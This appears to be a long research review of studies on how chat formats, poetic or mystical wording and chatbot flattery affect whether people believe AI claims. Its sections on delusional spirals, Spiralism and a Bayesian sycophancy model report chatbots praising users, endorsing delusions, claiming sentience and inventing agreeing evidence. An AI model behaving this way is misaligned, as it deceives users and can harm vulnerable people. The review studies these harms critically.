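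The experiment had no plain-text version either, so it is unclear whether the chat made the false claims more believable or the article made them less believable. For instance, advice to try urine therapy might look like a hoax on a news page but not in a chat window.

With only two false texts, the result could also depend on something peculiar to their topics, urine and blood pressure, however many people took part. The true texts had flaws too. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero acknowledge that the evidence for foot baths is limited, and the claim about vitamin C ignores the exception for people under heavy physical stress, so a well-informed reader might have rated it less accurate. But these flaws were the same in every format, so they affect the size of the gap between ratings of true and false texts more than how that gap differs between formats.

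The correlation between how often people used language models and how highly they rated the chat texts was only 0.01, which gives no sign that experience protects users. But with 146 people in the chat group, the study could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.23 or more.

### Earlier tests of interface and conversation

*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict this experiment. Its 606 participants read short encyclopedia texts about the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate, shown in ChatGPT's interface, on a Wikipedia page or with no interface. Each participant read two Wikipedia introductions and two of the same length written by ChatGPT.

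The interface made no difference to trustworthiness, with a median rating of 4.25 out of 5 for all three, and ratings for competence, which covered accuracy, completeness and knowledge, differed little between them. Participants found ChatGPT's texts clearer and more engaging than Wikipedia's, and read them slightly faster, but did not rate them as more competent or trustworthy. In other experiments, statements that are easier to read tend to seem truer. Ratings here were already high, which left little room for even a small increase.

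Huschens and colleagues had checked ChatGPT's texts and found no major mistakes, so their experiment tested only how an interface affects people's judgments of accurate text. Neither they nor Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found an effect on those judgments. These results don't rule out an effect on how people judge errors, which Huschens and colleagues could not have detected.

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 1,222 people in total for *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. Participants read answers to general-knowledge questions as a static encyclopedia entry, watched a chatbot type them out, or heard a voice assistant speak them. The information was the same in each format and included errors.

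Half of the answers each person saw contained mistakes. Some were contradictions that a reader could notice without knowing the subject. One answer correctly advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises, but said this would keep the wolf from noticing them. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was, and the researchers compared how well participants distinguished the accurate answers from the faulty ones.

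| Comparison of discernment | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken and static text | Worse when spoken (p < 0.001) | Worse when spoken (p = 0.008) |
| Typed-out and static text | No significant difference (p = 0.212) | Worse when typed out (p = 0.029) |
| Spoken and typed-out text | Worse when spoken (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.665) |

The evidence that people become worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones is consistent for speech and weaker for text that appears as if it were being typed, which is what most chatbot users see. Listeners usually hear an answer only once and cannot go back over it. People who watched the text being typed could reread it, so any loss of discernment there must have another cause.

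Anderl and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the difference. Participants found the typed-out and static answers equally easy to process, so processing fluency does not explain it. Participants also reported about the same mental effort in every version, which is some evidence against the idea that static pages prompt more careful reading.

People did feel more social presence, the sense of dealing with an intelligent being, with typed-out text than with static text. The averages on a seven-point scale were 3.72 and 2.49 respectively in the first experiment, and 3.53 and 2.56 in the second. People who felt more social presence also found the information more credible. This may be because people normally assume that someone in a conversation is trying to tell the truth, and assume the same of a chatbot that seems to be talking to them.

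This explanation remains tentative. The researchers did not directly manipulate social presence, and participants reported it only after rating all the answers, so those who found the answers convincing may have credited the chatbot with more intelligence for that reason. Controlling for social presence, fluency and enjoyment also did not substantially reduce the difference in credibility between the conversational and static versions. Anderl and colleagues note that these influences may have cancelled each other out, since the conversational versions had more social presence but were on average harder to process.

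In the second experiment, half of the participants saw versions without the names ChatGPT, Alexa or Wikipedia, and the results were the same, so brand names did not cause the difference in credibility. Participants said they trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots or voice assistants in general, yet they found the information more credible when it came from one of the conversational versions. Surveys of trust in chatbots may therefore underestimate how readily people believe a particular answer.

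Anderl and colleagues suggest that the interface made no difference in the 2023 experiment because that experiment, which used still images, made the conversation less noticeable. But Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also used still images, and their chat format made false texts more credible. The 2023 experiment included no false texts, which is at least as good an explanation.

### Texts that pass through many models

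In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran an experiment in which the wording itself changed. They passed a message along a chain of fresh copies of a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, as in the telephone game. Each copy received only the previous copy's message and was instructed to share the important parts with the next AI agent. After 100 steps, a final copy rewrote the message for a human reader.

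One test used ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The texts made the same factual points but ranged from timid ("tentative observation") to absolute ("mathematical fact"). Their assertiveness scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, started between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended close to 4.4. The hedged texts became more confident and the assertive ones less so.

Ghafouri and Ferrara then gave people a hedged text and an assertive one, either both in their original form or both after the chain. About 200 people took part in each survey and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

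| Rating | Hedged: original | Hedged: after the chain | Assertive: original | Assertive: after the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Would share the text | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |

Participants rated both texts as more credible. They were no more willing to use sweeteners themselves, and were slightly less willing after reading the hedged text, though that difference could be due to chance. But they were more willing to share the text, by up to one point. A more credible style may therefore help a claim spread even if readers don't act on it.

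Both texts gained while moving towards moderate confidence, and participants judged the new level more appropriate. Since the assertive text became less confident, the gains don't show that more confident wording is more credible. Participants may have just disliked the originals. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote some of the texts to be extreme, and few people would naturally write about sweeteners in either style.

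The experiment also let the model drop or rearrange facts at every step, so the texts may have become more credible because facts were missing. In a separate test by Ghafouri and Ferrara with a news article, only about 9 of 26 tracked details remained at the end of the chain, and readers' scores on factual questions fell from 81% to 42%. Hedges and quotations were among the first details to disappear. None of the sweetener texts was deliberately false, so the credibility ratings cannot show whether readers got better or worse at telling true claims from false ones.

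A polished, moderate style made some texts seem less genuine. When Ghafouri and Ferrara put emotional posts about a job change through the same process, readers' ratings of how genuine they were fell from 5.25 to 3.72 for a restrained post and from 6.02 to 4.74 for an intense one. Readers seem to want different things from a text depending on its purpose, so a style that makes a scientific summary more credible could make a prayer or a poem less convincing.

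The chains had a fixed instruction to pass on information, unlike the free conversations between copies of Claude, and they settled on moderate, analytical prose. Repetition between models does not by itself lead to mystical language.

### Text that appears slowly, quickly or backwards

The way text appears on a screen can affect how people see the system, even though it doesn't change what the text means. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, asked 297 people to imagine writing fiction or business documents with an AI tool. The tool continued each text by adding characters in one of five ways: in order at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute, or backwards or in random order at 600 words a minute. The researchers paired texts and display styles at random, so the quality of a text could not favour one style.

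On a scale from −2 to 2, trust averaged between 0.71 and 0.85 when the text appeared in order, with no significant difference between the three speeds. It fell to 0.49 when the text appeared backwards and 0.39 when it appeared in random order. But participants rated the text's quality highest at the medium speed, and found the tool more human-like at the slow and medium speeds than at the fast one. One participant said that slow text gave the illusion of a computer using more power, which led to "an assumption of an accurate response".

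These differences were small, and the drop in trust was partly reasonable. Another participant thought the tool with the scrambled text was malfunctioning, and a visible fault is a fair reason to be wary of a tool. The experiment also measured trust in the tool rather than belief in a claim, and the text was fiction, which has no accuracy to judge. The experiment is better evidence that people draw conclusions from how text looks than that its look leads them to believe false statements.

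### Facts and manner in conversations about conspiracy theories

An experiment on conspiracy theories suggests that the substance of an answer can matter much more than its form. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after discussing the theory with a language model that argued against it.

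Earlier experiments found that such conversations reduce belief in conspiracy theories. To learn why, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first study used GPT-4 with 1,290 participants, and their second used GPT-5.2 with 903.

| Version | Study | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | First | 10.9 |
| Model informs instead of trying to persuade | First | 11.6 |
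| Replies about half as long | First | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | First | 11.9 |
| Participants know that the model will try to persuade them | First | 9.1 |
| Model persuades without evidence or reasoning | First | 3.8 |
| Standard conversation | Second | 14.6 |
| One tailored message with no conversation | Second | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated subject | Second | 1.4 |

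Only removing evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. A single message worked nearly as well as a conversation, so much of the effect did not depend on a sense of dialogue. However, the comparisons in the first study could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, more than half of the full effect, so they could have missed smaller influences of length or framing.

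The version without evidence is the most relevant to poetic language. An automated judge found that the model used far more stories, metaphors and examples in it than in the standard conversation (a difference of 1.83 standard deviations), and more appeals to empathy. These did not make up for the missing facts. The result doesn't show that stories and metaphors are useless, because the model used them in place of evidence. To separate the effect of figurative language from the effect of missing evidence, researchers would have to have the model present the same facts both plainly and figuratively.

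Facts had the most influence in the conspiracy experiment, even though a chat window alone could raise the credibility of false claims in the health experiment. Participants in the health experiment read short texts on subjects they may have known little about and could not ask questions. Those in the conspiracy experiment already had a belief and reasons for it, and the model replied to those reasons. People may rely on form mainly when they have little else to judge by, although neither experiment tested this.

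Costello and colleagues also did not measure whether participants could tell real facts from false ones. Their model always argued against the participant's theory, and no version used invented evidence. The results show that people respond to specific facts, but a chatbot that made up a convincing statistic might have changed as many minds.

### The missing test of mystical wording

The most direct experiment would give people the same model answer in plain wording and in poetic, religious or mystical wording, then measure how accurate they think each version is. A search of one preprint server for papers from 2025 onwards found none. One may exist elsewhere, but for now the case that mystical wording makes a chatbot's claims more believable rests on indirect evidence.

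*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) used language models to repeat Hoogeveen and colleagues' experiment, which compared the credibility of meaningless statements from a scientist and a spiritual guru. People had given the scientist an average of 4.34 out of 7 and the guru 3.69. In most tests the models rated the guru higher, and in the others they showed no difference. The paper also tested equally meaningless statements that used the vocabulary of physics, and the models found the guru less credible when he made these. This suggests that models favour a match between speaker and vocabulary, but no people rated the physics versions, so the human results concern who was speaking and not how the statement was worded.

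The experiments on format are of little use for comparing plain replies with mystical ones, because both normally appear in the same chat window. If the window makes false claims more credible, it could do so for either kind of reply. Mystical wording would have an additional effect, which could make the claims more or less credible.

Some results suggest that ritual or scriptural wording would make a claim more believable. A reply that begins "Hear, O Seeker" addresses the reader directly, which might strengthen the sense of an intelligent presence. Other results suggest the opposite. Ritual speech is assertive, and the most assertive style was not the most credible one for a text about sweeteners. A verse of scripture in answer to a question about vitamins might also look like a malfunction, as text in random order did, though the same verse might seem appropriate in a personal conversation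 about grief.

An experiment could settle some of this by showing people true and false claims in the same chat window, in both plain and ritual wording. A third version in an elaborate but secular style, such as that of a legal contract, would show whether any effect came from the wording's religious associations or only from its strangeness. Researchers could also let half of the participants request the style, because people who ask for it are less likely to see it as a fault.

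## When poetic and mystical output is taken as insight

Readers who don't know who wrote a poem often like one by a language model as much as one by a person. In long conversations with a chatbot, some people have come to treat its mystical language as revelation, even though they knew they were talking to a machine. Neither kind of evidence isolates the effect of style on belief, because the poetry experiments measured how much readers liked the poems, and the chatbots in the recorded conversations also flattered their users.

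### Poems by unnamed authors

Porter and Machery (2024) asked people with no expertise in poetry to tell human poems from poems by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, according to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025). They also preferred the model's poems for beauty and rhythm. One, in the style of Lord Byron, describes a woman with "eyes that shine like stars above" and a broken heart.

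Marklová's team ran a similar experiment in Czech, which, like many languages, makes up less than 1% of typical training text. The researchers cut 16 published poems at a natural break and asked GPT-4.5 to write the next stanza. The 126 participants never saw both the model's stanza and the poet's for the same poem. They guessed who had written each stanza, then rated how much they liked it and whether it seemed meaningful, imaginative, playful or serious.

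Their guesses were right 45.8% of the time, and a background in poetry didn't help. On average they rated the model's stanzas at least as highly as the poets', but they gave lower ratings to stanzas they believed a model had written.

The more participants liked a stanza, the less likely they were to identify its author correctly. This is probably because they assumed good stanzas were written by a human, while the model had written more of the stanzas they liked best. If they had liked the human's and the model's stanzas equally, this assumption would have been right as often as wrong.

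The participants were students and acquaintances of the researchers, so they may not represent Czech readers in general. Judging a stanza on its own may also put the poet at a disadvantage, because the poet wrote it as part of a longer work. But the model had little help, since the researchers gave it a one-line request and didn't edit the results.

### Why suspicion lowers liking

In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied the link between liking a picture and believing that a person made it. They used a public test from the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures came from a person or an image generator, and then named a favourite. Of those who had judged their favourite, 76.6% thought that a person had made it. Among everyone else, 54.6% thought so of the same pictures. The link was about as strong for favourites that a machine had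 made, so people weren't simply recognising famous paintings.

The researchers found the same link in data from another of Porter and Machery's experiments, in which 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who wrote them. For each additional point on a seven-point quality scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to think the author was human.

People may enjoy a work more because they believe a person made it, or they may conclude that a person made it because they enjoyed it. Experiments can test the first possibility by showing people the same work with different information about its maker. In such experiments, people rate a painting as less beautiful, profound and valuable when they are told that a machine made it. The usual explanations are that people value the effort behind a work, a connection with its maker, and the maker's ability to feel and intend things.

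In Porter and Machery's experiment, telling readers whether a human wrote a poem changed its ratings by about as much as ratings differed between poems readers guessed were written by humans and poems they guessed were not. The effect of beliefs about authorship on liking therefore seems large enough to explain the whole link between the two, although liking a poem may also influence who readers think wrote it.

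Chatbot users know that a machine is writing, so blind tests probably overstate how much they would admire the same poem in a chat window. Users might admire it more if they came to believe that the chatbot had feelings and intentions, since people seem to find these lacking in a machine's work. None of these experiments tested whether that belief has an effect.

### Kitsch

Readers may like model-written texts partly because they are easy to enjoy. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue that language models systematically produce kitsch. They follow a philosophical account that defines kitsch as work that presents an emotionally charged subject competently and conventionally, and adds little to people's existing associations with it. Learning to predict the next word favours common phrases and themes, and training on people's preferences then favours answers with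 wide appeal.

To test the claim, the researchers took ten stories of about 500 words from the winners of a writing competition. GPT-4o summarised the premise of each one, then wrote a new story from the summary alone. Participants read pairs of stories and chose the kitschier one in each pair without knowing who had written either. In a pilot study, their choices split almost evenly, but they meant different things by "kitsch". The main study, with 101 participants, compared groups with different definitions.

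| What participants meant by kitsch | Participants | Chose the model's story as kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Sentimental or emotionally manipulative | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 70.6% |
| Badly written or in bad taste | 22 | 31.8% |
| Quirky, for a particular taste | 27 | 42.2% |

The result supports the theory only for readers whose definition of kitsch is close to the philosophers'. Readers who used "kitsch" to mean bad writing chose the human story as the more kitsch one about two-thirds of the time. The two groups' answers are compatible, because a story can be both more sentimental and better liked, and participants generally enjoyed the model's stories more.

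Klinge and colleagues list religion among the themes of kitsch, and compare kitsch to a mirror that reflects the reader's own emotions. On this view, a reader who is moved by a chatbot's line about cosmic unity may be responding to feelings they already had about the subject. Pseudo-profound statements are harder to classify as kitsch because they have no clear meaning, and the subject of kitsch should be instantly recognisable. But readers can recognise words such as "eternal" and "oneness" as spiritual even when they can't say what the sentence asserts.

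None of these experiments tested whether readers thought a text was true. A reader can enjoy the poem about the broken-hearted woman without believing anything about a real woman. High ratings show that model-written poetry can move people, but not that it convinces them, though being moved may make them more receptive to its claims.

### The Xeno Sutra

This distinction is harder to maintain with religious texts, because people often read them for truth as well as beauty. In *The Xeno Sutra*, Shanahan, Das and Thurman (2025) ask whether a scripture written by a model could have meaning or value from a Buddhist point of view.

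The example comes from a 29-turn conversation between Shanahan and OpenAI's o3 model. Shanahan first discussed consciousness and role play with the model, then asked it to play the being it wanted to become and to imagine meeting Maitreya, the future Buddha. Next, he asked it to recite a scripture so strange that "no human alive today can grasp its full meaning". The model wrote four versions, and Shanahan chose one for its striking imagery and apparent depth. The twelve verses of that version combine Buddhist ideas with the vocabulary of physics and computing, and include the line "This is the sutra that cannot be learned, only grown."

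The text links four syllables to a fracture, a mirror, lightning and a hush. Shanahan and colleagues read these as a story of how the world divides, the mind reflects on itself, insight comes, and silence follows. In another verse, readers go through a library and "an author walks away who has never existed before". The researchers read this as describing the training of a language model.

They conclude that readers can receive the text as a valid teaching, though not quite an authentic one. They think Buddhism is well placed to accept this, because many of its scriptures date from after the Buddha's lifetime and Tibetan tradition recognises teachings that special individuals discover later. But they describe the text as fiction produced in role play, say that such conversations never reveal an AI's "true voice", and don't treat the model as an authority. A reader can therefore find a passage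 worth thinking about without believing that its speaker knows anything.

The interpretation shows that learned readers can find rich meaning in the text, but it is weaker evidence that the model put it there. The model was asked for something beyond human understanding, so a reader's failure to understand the text could not count against it. Sperber's guru effect would protect a shallow text under this condition. Shanahan also chose the most promising of four versions, and the three interpreters brought extensive knowledge to it. The interpreters accept that a text gains meaning from the commentary it attracts. A stricter test would give all four versions to independent commentators and see whether they preferred the same one and found similar ideas in it.

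Shanahan and colleagues compare this use of AI to a powerful mind-altering drug. Models tend to please their users, so if someone wants to believe that they are talking to a god-like being and must deliver its message to humanity, a model may find a way to convince them.

### Records from 19 users

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined conversations in which something like this had happened. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One participant had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o.

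The researchers recruited participants through a survey for people who felt harmed and through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Some participants had featured in news reports. The researchers excluded records with no sign of delusion. Their figures therefore describe serious cases and can't measure how often chatbot users become deluded or how these conversations differ from ordinary ones.

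The team developed 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do, and used Gemini 3 Flash to apply them to every message. To check the results, people coded 20 messages for each code, ten that the model had flagged during sampling and ten chosen at random. The table shows the average rate of some of the chatbot's behaviours across participants, and how many of the ten flagged messages a majority of the human coders agreed with.

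| Chatbot's behaviour | Share of its messages | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Uses metaphysical themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restates what the user has said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorses a delusional idea | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
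| Claims a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |

These checks are small, but they suggest that the automated judge often found grand significance where people didn't. The human coders also agreed poorly with each other on the code for grand significance. The rates for metaphysical themes and claims of sentience look more reliable.

Moore and colleagues count six of the codes as sycophancy, including praise, restatement and grand significance. In one passage of the paper they report at least one of these in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, and in another passage, more than 80%. The true share could be lower because the judge made errors. They also found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages and metaphysical themes in 19.3%.

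The metaphysical code is based on a message's themes, such as awakening, souls, telepathy and emergence, and not on its style. It would include a dry paragraph on telepathy but exclude a rhapsodic one about baking bread. The study therefore shows that these conversations often turned to mystical subjects, but it doesn't measure how often the chatbots wrote in a mystical style.

The coders also had trouble deciding what mystical language meant. In one message, a chatbot wrote that it was "the lattice, the echo, the spiral itself". The researchers used this as an example of a message that should not count as a claim of sentience, because it isn't clearly about mental states. A user who already thought the chatbot was conscious might have read it as one.

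Psychiatrists have begun to publish their own records. According to Moore and colleagues, Pierre and colleagues described one person's delusional experience with a chatbot, and Olsen and colleagues found in psychiatrists' notes 38 patients who indicated that a chatbot may have played a harmful role. A count of patients can show that such cases reach clinics, but not whether the chatbot's style contributed to them.

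### Spiralism

Some users publish their chatbots' mystical writing. Adele Lopez investigated these users for *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post that began with the question of what chatbots were doing with users who had developed psychosis. She looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other websites, and concluded that psychosis was the wrong category for much of what she found.

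Lopez describes recurring AI characters, which she calls Spiral Personas, and an associated set of hopeful beliefs, Spiralism. She thinks most of the people involved take Spiralism at least somewhat seriously, and says most of the cases she came across began with GPT-4o. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up by another writer, describes the personas as spreading between users and models through "seeds" and "spores".

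Lopez calls a persona parasitic only if it has done tangible harm. The same pattern could arise if people copy texts they like and models continue them in a similar style, although the word "parasitic" suggests an organism with its own interests. *Persona Parasitology* notes that people had so far used the parasite comparison mostly to describe the phenomenon, and examines what the comparison predicts.

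With this method, she can show that many people have published similar writing and that some of them take it seriously. She can't show how common this is among chatbot users, because she searched for people who fitted the pattern and could find only those who posted in public. The similarity between accounts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because members of an online community can copy each other's prompts and vocabulary, and similar replies to the same prompt are not independent discoveries.

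Lopez has said she would like to study how consistently the main themes appear unprompted. Researchers could do this by starting new conversations with neutral messages and comparing the results with the published posts. Two copies of Claude discussed cosmic unity and sent strings of spiral emoji in their conversations with each other, so some of the vocabulary can appear without a community to spread it. But that doesn't show where any particular user's persona came from.

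### Flattery and mystical wording in the same messages

In Moore and colleagues' records, mystical themes occur alongside other things that could lead a user to believe a chatbot. The chatbot praises the user, restates and develops their ideas, and gives them personal attention. The user may also have been interested in mysticism from the start.

Some messages must have combined flattery with metaphysical themes. If 70% of a chatbot's messages are sycophantic and 41.7% have metaphysical themes, at least 11.7% must be both, because the two shares add up to 111.7%. The real overlap could be much larger. In one message in the codebook, a chatbot told a user, "You birthed the age of conscious emergence." The researchers use it as an example both of giving the user grand significance and of delusional thinking by the chatbot. The wording is also solemn and metaphorical, so if the user believed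 the message, the reason could have been the wording, the compliment or both.

The chatbots also responded to signs of attachment. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long as it did after other messages at the same point. A user who stayed for hundreds of messages may have done so more because of this attention than because of mystical prose. These are correlations too, since a user who was already attached to the chatbot would probably have written more anyway.

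Users sometimes asked for the mystical style. One wanted a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, and the chatbot wrote one describing a "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed" character. The user pasted it into several conversations and kept developing it, until the chatbot claimed that the message had produced emergent behaviour. Another user invented a new form of mysticism while writing stories about the cosmos, asked the chatbot to play a prophet, and eventually identified it with one of the beings in the texts. In both cases, the user's interest in ritual or mysticism came before at least some of the chatbot's mystical writing.

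Other users developed delusions about more technical subjects. Nine of the 19 records involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and one user became convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics. In another conversation, the chatbot used business rather than mystical language to flatter the user, calling an idea "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". Technical and mystical language can occur in the same conversation, so these cases don't provide a clean comparison. Still, they make it unlikely that users must read scripture-like prose to become deluded.

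### A model of selective agreement

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) left out style in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, a theoretical study from MIT and the University of Washington. They use "delusional spiralling" to mean becoming dangerously confident of an outlandish belief through long conversations with a chatbot. They simulated a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence but may be wrong about how the chatbot selects it.

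The user wants to know which of two opposing claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts with equal confidence in each. Every round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states one of the claims, choosing each as often as their confidence in it suggests. Someone who is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot obtains two facts. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the true claim and a 40% chance of favouring the false one.
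3. The chatbot reports something about one of the facts. In an impartial reply, it chooses a fact at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever most supports the claim the user has just stated, even if it has to invent it.
4. The user updates their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial multiplies the odds of a claim by 1.5 (0.6/0.4) for each reported fact that supports it. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% confident of the false claim within 100 rounds. A user who starts at even odds reaches that confidence after hearing 12 more misleading facts than correct ones, because 12 is the lowest whole-number power of 1.5 that exceeds odds of 99 to 1.

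Besides a sycophantic chatbot that could invent evidence, the researchers also tested one that reports only true facts. Suppose it is sycophantic in every reply and the user states the false claim. Each of the two facts available to it has a 60% chance of favouring the truth, so both do 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. Otherwise, the chatbot can report a fact that favours the false claim. The user therefore hears support for the false claim in 64% of such rounds, compared with 60% if the claim were true and the chatbot impartial.

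When the user states the true claim, the chatbot reports a misleading fact only if both facts are misleading, or 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. For a user whose confidence in the false claim is q, the overall chance of hearing a misleading fact is

0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

This exceeds one half once q is above about 0.71. Below that level, the evidence tends to bring the user back towards the truth, but above it, the user tends to become more confident of the false claim. An early run of bad luck can push q past that level, since three more misleading facts than correct ones raise it from 0.5 to 0.77.

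The researchers ran 10,000 simulated conversations for each rate of sycophancy, from never to always, and compared the results with those for a chatbot that was always impartial. Some simulated users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often it was.

| Chatbot | User | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Can invent facts | Unaware of sycophancy | More common as sycophancy increases, up to half of conversations |
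| Reports only true facts | Unaware of sycophancy | Less common than with invented facts, but still increase with sycophancy |
| Can invent facts | Aware of possible sycophancy | Much rarer, but above the impartial level when 10–50% of replies are sycophantic |
| Reports only true facts | Aware of possible sycophancy | Rarer than for unaware users, but above the impartial level when at least 20% of replies are sycophantic |

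Awareness of sycophancy helps most when a chatbot constantly makes up claims that agree with the user, because that pattern is easier to notice than a selective choice of true facts. Chandra and colleagues connect this to the cases of Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral into delusion. Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, believed that he was trapped in a false universe. Brooks thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

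The model shows that sycophancy alone can mislead a user who reasons well. It can't show how much of any real person's delusion came from sycophancy, because its users have no loneliness, desires or previous beliefs, and consider only one question. The unaware user is also only ideal in a limited sense, because they start with a false idea of how the chatbot chooses its replies.

### What register could add

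In the model, a reply contains only a fact's number and which claim the fact favours, so it has no tone, rhythm or imagery. A long conversation can therefore lead someone to a false belief even when style plays no part. Records that contain both mystical language and delusion can't show that the language caused the delusion, because the sycophancy in the same records might have been enough to cause it.

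Register could still speed up the process. Suppose solemn wording made users treat each fact as if it multiplied the odds by 2 instead of 1.5. They would then need only 7 more misleading facts than correct ones to become 99% confident of the false claim, and a lead of two would take them past the point where agreement tends to carry them further. Correct facts would also carry more weight, so users heading towards the truth would reach it sooner too. The experiments on rhyme and insight suggest wording can make a claim seem truer, but none measured an effect like this in a long conversation.

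Mystical wording might also make agreement harder to recognise. A reply that describes the user's idea as a stage in the awakening of the universe can sound like an independent discovery rather than another way of saying "You're right". If so, users would underestimate how often the chatbot was agreeing with them. But some might notice the agreement more easily because the praise is so extravagant.

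Mystical wording often comes with claims that can't be checked, which could also matter. A user with a theory about vaccines may encounter a fact that counts against it, but no fact counts against the claim that someone has birthed an age of conscious emergence. In the simulations, a chatbot that always invented agreement gave unaware users no information about the truth, and about half of them became confident of the false claim. An uncheckable claim leaves a user in a similar position, except that there is no correct answer to reach. This effect would come from what the chatbot claims, so the same claim in plain wording should have it too.

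To separate these influences, researchers could have a chatbot either agree with users or challenge them, in either plain or mystical wording, while keeping the facts the same. If mystical wording made users more confident only when the chatbot agreed with them, it would be strengthening the effect of sycophancy. If it also made the challenges more persuasive, it would be making claims seem truer whether or not users already believed them. The study would need to use harmless topics. It would also need participants with different levels of interest in mysticism, because those who already enjoy such language may respond to it most.

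Researchers could get a first indication from Moore and colleagues' records without exposing anyone to new risks. The existing analysis estimates how likely one kind of message is to follow another, and it can take a third kind into account. Researchers could use it to compare how often users expressed delusional ideas soon after mystical messages with and without flattery. They would first have to code wording separately from subject, because the current coding would count a plain message about souls as mystical but not a rhapsodic one about bread.

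## Whether style tells a reader anything about correctness

The recorded conversations contain both mystical wording and false beliefs, so a cautious reader might trust ornate answers less. This makes sense only if models write ornately more often when they are wrong than when they are right.

### Style as evidence

Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, gives the size of the adjustment:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(style | correct) / P(style | wrong)

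The odds that an answer is correct after the reader considers its style (the posterior odds) equal the odds before (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(style | correct) / P(style | wrong). This ratio is the share of correct answers that have the style divided by the share of wrong answers that have it. A ratio of 1 means that the style carries no information about correctness, and a ratio below 1 is a reason to trust the answer less.

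Suppose a chatbot gets 80% of its answers right, and that 10% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones are ornate. Out of 1,000 answers, 80 of the 800 correct ones and 40 of the 200 wrong ones would be ornate. An ornate answer would therefore have about a 67% chance of being correct, compared with 80% for answers overall.

| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornate | 80 | 40 | 67% |
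| Plain | 720 | 160 | 82% |
| All | 800 | 200 | 80% |

An ornate answer is twice as likely to be right as wrong. A plain style is only weak evidence of correctness, since it raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 82%. A reader who rejected every ornate answer would still accept 160 of the 200 errors.

If the user asked for a poem, every answer is in verse, whether right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 80%. Models may be less accurate when they write verse, in which case the reader should start from a lower figure for any answer to such a request, but the verse still doesn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones.

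### Models trained to be warm

The best measurements concern warmth, which is a tone rather than a register. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to make them warmer. They instructed it to preserve all factual details while validating the user's feelings and writing as if to a trusted friend, according to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They then fine-tuned Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies.

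The researchers gave the original and warm versions of each model the same questions, 125 from the Disinfo test and 500 from each of the other tests. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marks against human marks.

| Test | Subject | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
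| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

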